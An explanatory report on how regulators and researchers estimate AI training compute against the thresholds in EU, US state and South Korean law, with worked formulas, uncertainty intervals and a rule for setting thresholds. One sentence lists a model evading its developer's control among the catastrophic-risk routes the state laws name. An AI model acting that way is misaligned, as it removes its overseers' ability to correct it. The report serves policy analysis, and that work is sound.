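# Estimating AI compute thresholds and deployment risks from scarce data

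## What has to be estimated and why the evidence is thin

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. Several laws now use it to decide which developers have the heaviest safety duties. Applying those laws requires knowing how much compute went into a particular model, how many models will exceed a given threshold, and how often a deployed model will cause serious harm. Hardly anyone outside the developers can observe these numbers, so regulators, auditors and researchers estimate them, often from very little data.

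Suppose a company releases a capable new model and publishes nothing about how it trained it. Under the European Union's AI Act, if the training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the model is presumed to be among the "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. If no notification arrives, officials at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, cannot tell from the product whether the run stayed below 10^25 FLOP or the company owes a notice that it has not sent.

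The Commission may designate a model without notification from its provider. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria, which include compute "indicated by a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training. The drafters evidently expected that officials would sometimes have to infer a model's training compute.

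### Why laws count compute, and where the lines sit

Legislators use compute as a proxy for what a model can do. In Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints, they describe it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". A developer can also calculate it while planning a training run, before there is a model to test. The total covers everything the developer does before deployment to make the model more capable: pre-training (the long first stage of learning from a mass of data), generating synthetic data, and fine-tuning (further training on narrower material).

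The EU has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as a general-purpose AI model. It comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), not from the Act. As an indicative test, a model counts if it exceeds 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model above the threshold that can only transcribe speech is excluded, and a model below it with broad abilities can still qualify. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training content, with some relief for free open-source models, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

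The upper line, 10^25, is in the Act itself. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", though the provider may try to rebut this. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, and can amend the line. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out the further duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Hogan Lovells' chart adds cybersecurity. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Secondary accounts sometimes confuse the two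 tiers. For instance, Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* gives 10^25 as the line above which a model counts as general-purpose.

American states have set their threshold ten times higher. The National Law Review counts California as the first state to legislate broadly on advanced models, with SB 53. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word. All three count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total.

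A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of its risk assessments. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which the other two states do not (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

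South Korea uses 10^26 too, but only together with two other tests. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the system must also use state-of-the-art technology and have a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The developer then owes the ministry a risk-management programme and an incident-response system, which Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, describes in detail. (Eichen gives the unit as operations per second. That would be a speed, whereas the criterion concerns a cumulative total.)

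| Law using 10^26 | Applies from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | AGORA; National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | New York State Senate; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Davis Wright Tremaine |
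| South Korea AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year | 24 hours | Eichen; International Trade Administration |

The United States has no federal equivalent. The FRONTIER Act, which would use the same 10^26 threshold, was still a bill at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors were rewriting the clause on state laws.

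### Measurements, forecasts and decisions

Different things make the numbers in these debates right or wrong. The compute used to train a finished model has a definite total once the counting rules are fixed, and anyone with the developer's logs could check an outsider's estimate against it.

The number of models that will exceed 10^26 can only be forecast. Mondaq cites analysts who expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Nobody can verify those figures today, even with full access, and developers could make them wrong by changing their plans. The harm a model will do once deployed also has to be forecast, which is harder because an alarming estimate may prompt safeguards that prevent the harm.

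The 10^25 threshold is a decision rather than a factual claim. It can be judged only by whether it catches the models legislators wanted to catch, with drawbacks they would accept. People who agree on every measurement may still disagree about that.

The distinction between a chosen threshold and an estimated quantity matters most when a number changes. Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines set the indicative threshold for general-purpose models at 10^22, and that the final version raised it tenfold. The increase was a policy choice that left fewer models above the threshold, and it doesn't imply that anyone had measured compute wrongly. If a research group raised its estimate of one model's compute tenfold, it would be conceding that its earlier figure was badly off. The 10^25 threshold is also meant to change. In another extract from Recital 111 that Mishcon de Reya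 reprints, the legislators call it an "initial threshold", to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

The estimates depend on one another. Legislators choose a threshold partly by how many models they expect it to cover, and forecasters predict that number by extrapolating from past models. If the compute estimates for past models are too low, the forecast probably will be too, and the threshold may cover more models than intended.

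### Why there is so little to go on

Secrecy is the obvious reason the evidence is thin. Coverage under California's law depends on training compute, but developers don't have to include that figure in their transparency reports, which must give details such as release date, languages and intended uses. They may also redact trade secrets from what they publish. So when Mondaq puts the number of models above 10^26 at "only a handful", readers cannot check the count against the required disclosures. The state seems aware of the problem, because its Department of Technology must consider in its annual review of the definitions whether people other than the developer could verify who is covered.

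The record is also short. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents under SB 53 is not due until January 2027. New York's follows a year later, and the Illinois bill gives its agency until January 2029. Even then, the summaries will be anonymised and aggregated. Anyone estimating the rate of such incidents now has no official data series to use, and the first few entries will partly reflect developers learning what they have to report.

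Waiting will not solve the problem that the worst events are rare. The three state laws define a catastrophic risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage, through specified routes such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. If such incidents happened at random about once every ten years, a rate invented for illustration, about nine years in ten would pass without one. Most years would also pass without one at half or double that rate, so a year without an incident does little to show which rate is right.

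Finally, a model's compute total can grow after its release, because the state laws count later training. In an invented example, a developer finishes a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, then uses another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, above the threshold. An outside estimate that was accurate for the original run could then be wrong about the model's legal status. Recital 111 refers instead to computation "prior to deployment", so one model may have different totals under different laws.

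### Who produces the estimates

Developers are the first source of compute estimates because they hold the training logs. Even they have to forecast, because the EU's two-week notification period can start when a company learns that a run will cross the compute threshold, well before the run ends. Developers also have the most to lose from a high figure, which is a reason to want an estimate from someone else.

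The AI Office can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations and demand corrective steps, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An official may therefore start with a guess based on public evidence and later replace it with an estimate based on the company's records.

Outside evaluators and auditors see only what a developer shows them or what a law entitles them to see. The Illinois General Assembly's text gives an auditor the unredacted versions of published documents, but the auditor's task is to check compliance with the law, which is narrower than making a new estimate of the risk. The research group METR tests what frontier models can do and examines developers' claims about risk. Epoch AI, also a research group, estimates training compute largely from public information. As of July 2025, Epoch had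 identified at least 201 models above the EU's 10^23 threshold and another 126 that may have passed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

### What a published figure can mean

Suppose an analyst at the AI Office gathers what is public about the undisclosed training run and arrives at the following probabilities. The numbers are invented, and the legal threshold is 10 on this scale.

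| Training compute, in units of 10^24 FLOP | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

A point estimate is a single figure offered for an unknown quantity, and this table supports at least three of them. The most likely value is 6, which has the highest probability. The median, the middle of the distribution, is 8: the chance of a lower figure and the chance of a higher one are both 40%. The expected value, or mean, is the average of all the values weighted by their probabilities:

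0.10 × 4 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.20 × 8 + 0.20 × 12 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 60 = 12.2

The most likely value and the median lie below the threshold while the mean lies above it, although all three come from the same beliefs. If an analyst reported only "we estimate 1.2 × 10^25", most readers would think that the model had probably crossed the threshold, when the chance of that in the table is 40%. The unlikely largest value pulls the mean up, since the 5% chance of 60 contributes as much to the sum as the 15% chance of 20.

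For the legal question, the officials want the probability of exceeding 10, and the mean is a poor guide to it. The mean is more useful for estimating harm. If a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and otherwise causes no harm, the median and the most likely amount of harm are both zero, and only the mean reflects the danger.

An interval is a range with a probability attached. Here the range from 4 to 20 holds 95% of the probability, so it is a 95% interval. Without the percentage, readers would have to guess how often the true value falls outside the range. A lower bound gives only a minimum. If a verified invoice (also invented) proved that the company had used at least 3 × 10^24 FLOP, that figure would be a lower bound, and the true total could be slightly higher or twenty times higher. Epoch's "at least 201" is a lower bound on a count, so it would still be correct if all 126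 of the doubtful models qualified and the count rose to 327.

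## Estimating how much compute a model used

There are two standard ways to calculate training compute, one from the chips used and how long they ran, and the other from the model's size and the amount of data it processed. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) covers both, and developers may use either. Outsiders use the same formulas but usually have to guess some of the inputs.

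### From chips and time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the maximum number of operations per second the manufacturer lists for the chip. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips reach, averaged over the run. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data and some calculations cannot start until others finish.

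The European Commission applies the formula to an image generator it calls Model B, one of the eight small models behind its 10^23 threshold. The developer had published the total chip time, 200,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors, which gives the first two factors already multiplied together. The Commission assumed a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 = 1.08 × 10^23

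The utilisation figure is a guess, and here it determines whether the model falls above or below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs. At 40%, Model B comes to 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

A chip's peak speed depends on how precisely it stores numbers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 as about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision, so an outsider who knows the chips and the hours but guesses the wrong number format will be off by about a factor of two.

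### From parameters and data

The architecture method needs no information about chips. For most language models it comes down to

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it processes.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model computes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how the error depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result to continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass,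 according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so the backward pass adds four operations, for a total of six.

Erben and colleagues checked this shortcut on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. For about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count. The shortcut leaves out the work of relating each token to the others around it, which grows with the length of the text. Most of Llama's training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and only about 5% used texts of 131,000. A model trained mainly on very long texts would need the detailed count.

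The hardware formula also gives a rough check on the Llama figure. Meta used 16,384 H100s. Assuming 40% utilisation, 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take them about 67 days. This fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as usual for a leading model.

Mistakes in the inputs cause bigger errors than the shortcut does. A token counts each time the model processes it. Another of the European Commission's small models was trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so the token count for the formula is 10 trillion. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and the formula should include only those active parameters. If one parameter in twenty is active, using the total makes the estimate twenty times too high.

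Epoch AI prefers the architecture method when the information is available, because it avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, because it works for any training technique and developers regard their chip hours as less sensitive than the model's design or the size of its dataset. However, regulators cannot tell from chip hours how many operations each technique used, which they need to know if the law counts only some techniques.

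Estimates from the two methods usually agree within a factor of two. They differed by at most a factor of 1.7 in Epoch AI's comparison, and by an average factor of 1.4 across the 23 models that Erben and colleagues studied. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product). When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, this mean is within a factor of about 1.2 of each. Agreement is only limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a developer may leave a whole stage of training out of both the chip hours and the token count. The two estimates would then match, but both would be too low.

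### What counts towards the total

Judging whether an estimate is accurate requires knowing which operations it should include. For systemic-risk models, Recital 111 gives the general rule, and the European Commission gives examples of what is included and excluded.

| Counts towards the total | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Anything that directly updates the model's parameters, such as pre-training and fine-tuning | Failed experiments and exploratory research |
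| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Training the parent model in distillation, where a model learns to imitate another |
| | Training helper models, such as those that score answers |
| | Testing the model, and repeating calculations to save memory |

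For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates parameters, so one model can have two different compute totals under the same law.

These choices can matter more than measurement error. In an invented example, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Half a trillion of those tokens are synthetic. A larger model, with 400 billion parameters, wrote ten times that many, and the developer kept the best tenth. Writing a token requires only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so the 5 trillion tokens cost

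2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

For this perfectly measured training run, the total under the Commission's rules is 1.12 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. If the rules counted only the samples that the developer kept, the same run's total would be 7.6 × 10^24. If the developer had used public synthetic data instead, it would be 7.2 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would also count only 7.2 × 10^24, because they treat reusable synthetic data like any other dataset, although they acknowledge that the recital to the Act mentions synthetic data by name.

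Combining models can make an even larger difference. Erben and colleagues imagine a developer combining ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's rule adds up the compute used to train all the parameters that go into the combined model, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

Excluding parent models' compute lowers a model's total. Suppose a developer spends 10^26 FLOP on a large model and then 5 × 10^24 on a small one that learns to imitate it (these figures are also invented). The small model stays below the EU threshold even though much of its ability comes from the large run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites a similar case, in which small models learn from a larger model's synthetic data, as a reason "training compute" is hard to define.

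Outside estimators also have their own rules for counting compute. Epoch AI, for instance, records fine-tuning in a separate column of its database, whereas the EU and the American states include it in the total. Anyone comparing Epoch AI's figures with a legal threshold has to allow for this difference.

### What a 30% margin allows

The European Commission lets developers estimate compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, for example when a developer must make the estimate before training is complete.

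If a developer reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the margin runs from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The developer could therefore meet the standard of accuracy while reporting a figure below the threshold for a model that is above it. This can happen with any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and the threshold. Conversely, a model reported at 1.4 × 10^25 could be just under the threshold. The Commission attaches no probability to the margin, so officials cannot say how often to expect the true figure to fall outside it.

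Outsiders generally do worse. If an estimate of 8 × 10^24 could be off by a factor of two, the true figure could be anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues are not very concerned about errors of this size, because legal thresholds are powers of ten and a model at 2 × 10^25 would stay in the same class if it were estimated at 4 × 10^25. That is reasonable for models far from a threshold, but not for a model just below one, where a developer hoping to avoid the heavier duties would want to be.

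### When the developer discloses nothing

For many leading models, the public knows neither the chip hours nor the number of tokens. In these cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Models with more training compute tend to score higher, so a score is some evidence of compute.

Epoch collects benchmark scores for models whose compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute and uses the curve to estimate the undisclosed compute of a model from its score. It then takes the median of these estimates. Since newer models score higher with the same compute, Epoch fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

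To test the method, Epoch held back the models with known compute one at a time and estimated each from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Four of the results were:

| Model held back | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
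| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |

The method wrongly puts Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold. An efficient developer's model looks like one that used more compute, and the problem gets worse as techniques improve. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro came out later than the models used to fit the curves, so Epoch declined to estimate its compute from its scores.

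Sometimes the best available evidence is a developer's comment about cost. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch inferred from this that training used between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a nearly tenfold range.

Published estimates can also change a lot when new evidence appears. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP gave 6.4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, based on benchmark scores and marked as low-precision. Epoch's later analysis of OpenAI's spending used evidence about the data centre, including satellite images, to estimate that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and that the training run lasted 90 to 165 days (both ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile). Epoch did not convert these ranges into a FLOP figure. Under the hardware formula, with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and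 an assumed utilisation of 40%, the two low ends give 1.2 × 10^26 and the two high ends give 5.7 × 10^26. Even the lower result is about twice the listed figure, and would move the model from below to above the 10^26 threshold that American states now use. The low ends would match the original estimate only if utilisation were about 20%.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each record "confident" (accurate within a factor of 3), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 30), and defines these ranges as 90% intervals. A speculative record may rest on leaks, or on a developer's statement that training took "months". Even a "confident" estimate must be above 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or below about 3.3 × 10^24, for its whole interval to lie on one side of the EU threshold of 10^25.

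### Turning guesses into an interval

In the earlier example, an analyst at the AI Office put probabilities on the compute behind an undisclosed training run. The analyst could get such probabilities by giving each factor in the hardware formula a range and then combining the ranges. All the numbers in the table below are invented, and the analyst is 90% sure that each range contains the true value.

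| Factor | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ middle | Square of its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,000 | 6,000 | 18,000 | 3 | 0.228 |
| Days | 18 | 36 | 72 | 2 | 0.091 |
| Peak speed (10^15 per second) | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.023 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 0.031 |

Each middle value is the geometric mean of the low and high ends, so the ratio of high to middle equals the ratio of middle to low. Multiplying the four middle values, with days converted to seconds at 86,400 per day, gives the analyst's median of 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

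Multiplying the four low ends together, and then the four high ends, gives a range from 6.2 × 10^23 to 1.0 × 10^26. This is much too wide for a 90% range, because the total would reach either end only if the analyst had made a large error in the same direction on all four factors, and independent errors usually cancel in part.

We can calculate how much the errors in the factors cancel by taking logarithms, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition and the variances of independent quantities add. The base-10 logarithm of each "high ÷ middle" figure measures the uncertainty in that factor. The squares of these logarithms add up to 0.373, and the square root of that is 0.61. Since 10^0.61 is about 4.1, the 90% interval for the total extends a factor of 4.1 either side of the median, from 1.9 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^25.

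To find the probability of exceeding the threshold, the analyst can assume that the logarithm of the total follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. In a bell curve, a 90% interval reaches 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, so here one standard deviation is 0.61 ÷ 1.645 = 0.37. The threshold of 10^25 is 1.27 times the median, and the logarithm of 1.27 is 0.10. That is 0.28 standard deviations above the middle, and 39% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. The model probably stayed below 10^25, with a 39% chance that it did not. (The mean, at about 1.1 × 10^25, is on the other side of the line.)

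The four errors may not be independent. If one unreliable leak supplied both the chip count and the duration, both may be too high. In the worst case, where all four errors are perfectly correlated, the very wide range becomes the correct 90% interval. But the probability of exceeding the threshold rises only to 44%, because the median is so close to the threshold that the model could easily fall on either side, whatever the spread.

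The last column also shows that the chip count accounts for about 60% of the total variance, so the analyst should investigate it first, perhaps by studying the company's purchases or satellite images of the data centre. The probability of exceeding 10^25 would rise to 70% if the cluster turned out to hold exactly 10,000 chips, and fall to 11% if it held 4,000. Learning the exact utilisation would make much less difference.

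### Checking a declared figure

Auditors and officials have an easier task when the developer has declared a total, because they can look for inconsistencies. Erben and colleagues recommend comparing estimates from the hardware and architecture methods, and perhaps a third based on the energy used in training. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, which is a lenient test. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP could understate its tokens and report 9 × 10^24 by the architecture method. An estimate from its true chip hours would be only 2.2 times higher, and honest estimates can differ by nearly that much. A more careful developer could falsify both sets of inputs so that they matched, and a regulator without access to the hardware could not tell.

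Cloud companies could supply independent evidence, since they bill customers for chips and hours. Their records give an upper bound on the compute used in a training run, because the customer may have used some of the chips for other work. The obstacles to using these records are mostly legal and practical. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, a developer can split a run between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

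Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This method also infers compute from benchmark scores, so it has the same weakness. If Qwen-2.5 72B's developer had honestly declared 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, Epoch's curves would have implied nearly twice that figure. An outlier is a good reason to ask for the training logs, but it doesn't prove that the developer lied.

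If nobody declares a run, there is no reported compute figure to check. Erben and colleagues discuss finding such runs through identity checks on large cloud customers, a register of large computing clusters, and protection for whistleblowers.

Auditors with access to a company's internal records might do considerably better. In their November 2026 proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen argue that auditing could limit error to about 6%. That figure concerns how a company divides its chip hours among activities such as research and serving customers, so it does not apply directly to a single model's total FLOP.

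### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Reinforcement learning makes all of these estimates less reliable. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Writing an attempt takes a forward pass for every token, and the developer may discard many attempts without training on them. Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes eight tokens for each one it trains on. Training then takes 8 × 2 + 6 = 22 operations per parameter for each training token, nearly four times the 6 in the standard formula.

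The ratio was far more extreme for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and searched through possible continuations before choosing each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that the search used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the result used 10^11. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

The hardware method includes the compute used to generate attempts. But an outsider would need to know how long this stage lasted and how many chips it used, and utilisation may differ from pre-training.

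This mattered little while the stages after pre-training were small. Until recently, developers of most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything after it, according to Epoch AI. That began to change around September 2024 with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model, Erben and colleagues cite a post-training share of about 20%. For the extra training of OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI used a range of 1% to 30% of the compute that went into the underlying model. If the underlying model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, an extra 1% would leave the total below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but an extra 30% would bring it to 1.04 × 10^25. An outsider who knew exactly how much compute pre-training used could therefore still not tell whether the finished model exceeded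 the threshold.

The new techniques affect compute estimates based on benchmark scores the most. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these techniques can match a given level of performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. It also thinks that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 while outperforming it on many useful tasks. Curves based on older models would greatly overestimate such a model's compute, and Epoch AI does not use them for reasoning models. It lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 as probably above 10^25, based on the models they seem to build on and the hardware OpenAI had, but gives no figure for either.

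## Choosing where to set a compute threshold

An exact compute total determines a model's legal status only after someone has set a threshold. Lawmakers and officials have chosen thresholds of 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP for different purposes, but they have published little evidence for any of them.

### Where the numbers came from

The EU's reason for setting its threshold at 10^25 is hard to trace. The AI Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Erben and colleagues, advising the Commission's own research centre, could say only that lawmakers "likely" chose 10^25 to capture models at that level when they drafted the Act. The Council and Parliament reached their final agreement in December 2023, so the threshold probably reflects the most advanced models of that time. Much of the later argument about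 the threshold arises because it has stayed the same while the most advanced models have improved.

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the safety tests that followed. The order gives no reason for the figure, which was meant to apply only until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23, so its drafters evidently thought that the danger of a given amount of compute depends on the training data.

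President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California, New York and Illinois use its threshold in their laws, along with its phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The same phrase appears in the federal bill discussed below, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The repeated wording suggests that later drafters copied the threshold rather than working it out themselves.

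The European Commission's reasoning for 10^23 FLOP, the EU's indicative threshold for general-purpose models, is public. The Commission started from a recital to the Act under which models with at least a billion parameters, trained on "a large amount of data", count as general. To turn that into a compute threshold, officials had to decide how much data is large. By the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^22 FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens and 10^23 after about 17 trillion, and either could count as a large amount of data.

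The Commission chose its threshold by looking at example models. Its consultation paper had proposed 10^22, and several of the models it listed had used less than 10^23. Officials then decided that these models were unrepresentative because academic groups and research non-profits had trained them purely for research. The final list has eight models of roughly a billion parameters, and the Commission describes 10^23 as typical for such models when they are trained on large amounts of data.

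With so few examples, the choice of which ones to include changed the threshold tenfold, though there is a sensible legal argument for leaving out research models, since the Act is aimed at products on the market. One of the eight, the image generator in the earlier calculation, falls above or below the threshold depending on a guess about chip utilisation. The Commission itself calls compute an imperfect proxy and says its approach may change as the technology and the market do.

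### A rule for placing the line

Officials can choose a compute threshold without knowing where danger begins, but they need a rough idea of how uncertain they are and a view on whether setting the threshold too high or too low would be worse.

Let X be the unknown amount of training compute at which models become dangerous. If the threshold is above X, some dangerous models are not covered, and if it is below X, developers of harmless models have duties they should not have. Suppose each order of magnitude of error adds a loss of *a* when the threshold is too high and *b* when it is too low. For example, if the threshold is 10^26 and X is 10^24, the loss is 2*a*.

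Write *t* for the base-10 logarithm of the threshold and *x* for the logarithm of X. The expected cost is then

*a* × (average of *t* − *x*, counted as zero when *x* is higher) + *b* × (average of *x* − *t*, counted as zero when *t* is higher)

Now raise the threshold by a tiny step. Let *p* be the probability that X lies below the threshold. In that case the step lets through a few more dangerous models, at a cost of *a* per unit of the step. With probability 1 − *p*, X lies above the threshold and the step frees a few more harmless models, which saves *b* per unit. Raising the threshold is worthwhile as long as *b*(1 − *p*) is greater than *ap*. The best place to stop is where the two are equal:

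*ap* = *b*(1 − *p*), so *p* = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

The best threshold is therefore the *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*) quantile of X, the value that X falls below with that probability. This is the median if both mistakes are equally bad, and lower if missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake.

Suppose officials believe that danger most likely begins around 10^26, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Suppose also that they consider missing a dangerous model four times as bad as needlessly covering a harmless one. The formula gives 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 20%. The 20% point of a bell curve lies 0.84 standard deviations below the middle, so the logarithm of the threshold is 26 − 0.84 = 25.16, and the threshold is about 1.4 × 10^25.

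The next table keeps the median at 10^26 and varies the other two inputs.

| Relative cost of a missed dangerous model | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the cost of needless coverage | 2.6 × 10^26 | 6.9 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^27 |
| The same | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 4 times | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 9 times | 2.3 × 10^25 | 5.2 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^23 |

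The officials who choose a threshold of 1.4 × 10^25 think there is an 80% chance that danger begins above it. Their best estimate of where danger begins is about seven times the threshold, so reading the threshold as that estimate would misrepresent their view.

The misunderstanding would get worse if the threshold later moved. Suppose research halves the officials' uncertainty but leaves their median estimate of the danger point at 10^26. The best threshold would rise from 1.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25, and critics might say the officials had been alarmist at first, even though their median estimate had not changed.

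The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer from a threshold how someone weighs the two mistakes, given their beliefs about X. With the same median and a standard deviation of one, a threshold of 10^25 sits at the 16% quantile, which is right if missing a model is about 5.3 times as bad as covering one needlessly. Somebody who prefers 10^26 may have the same beliefs about X but weigh the two mistakes equally, and in that case more evidence about AI models would not resolve the disagreement.

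The rule's assumptions are too simple. There are more small models than large ones, so each further order of magnitude down brings in more developers, and the burden of setting the threshold too low probably rises faster than linearly. One missed model could also do far more harm than the others. X is also unlikely to be a single number, because a model trained on virology papers may be dangerous at a level of compute where a general chatbot isn't.

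A bigger difficulty is that the officials first need a probability distribution for X. Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as "poorly understood", which is a reason to use a wide distribution. In the table's column for the widest distribution, the threshold ranges from 2.7 × 10^23 to 4.8 × 10^27 depending on the relative costs. The rule is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for producing a threshold they would all accept.

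### What pushes a threshold up or down

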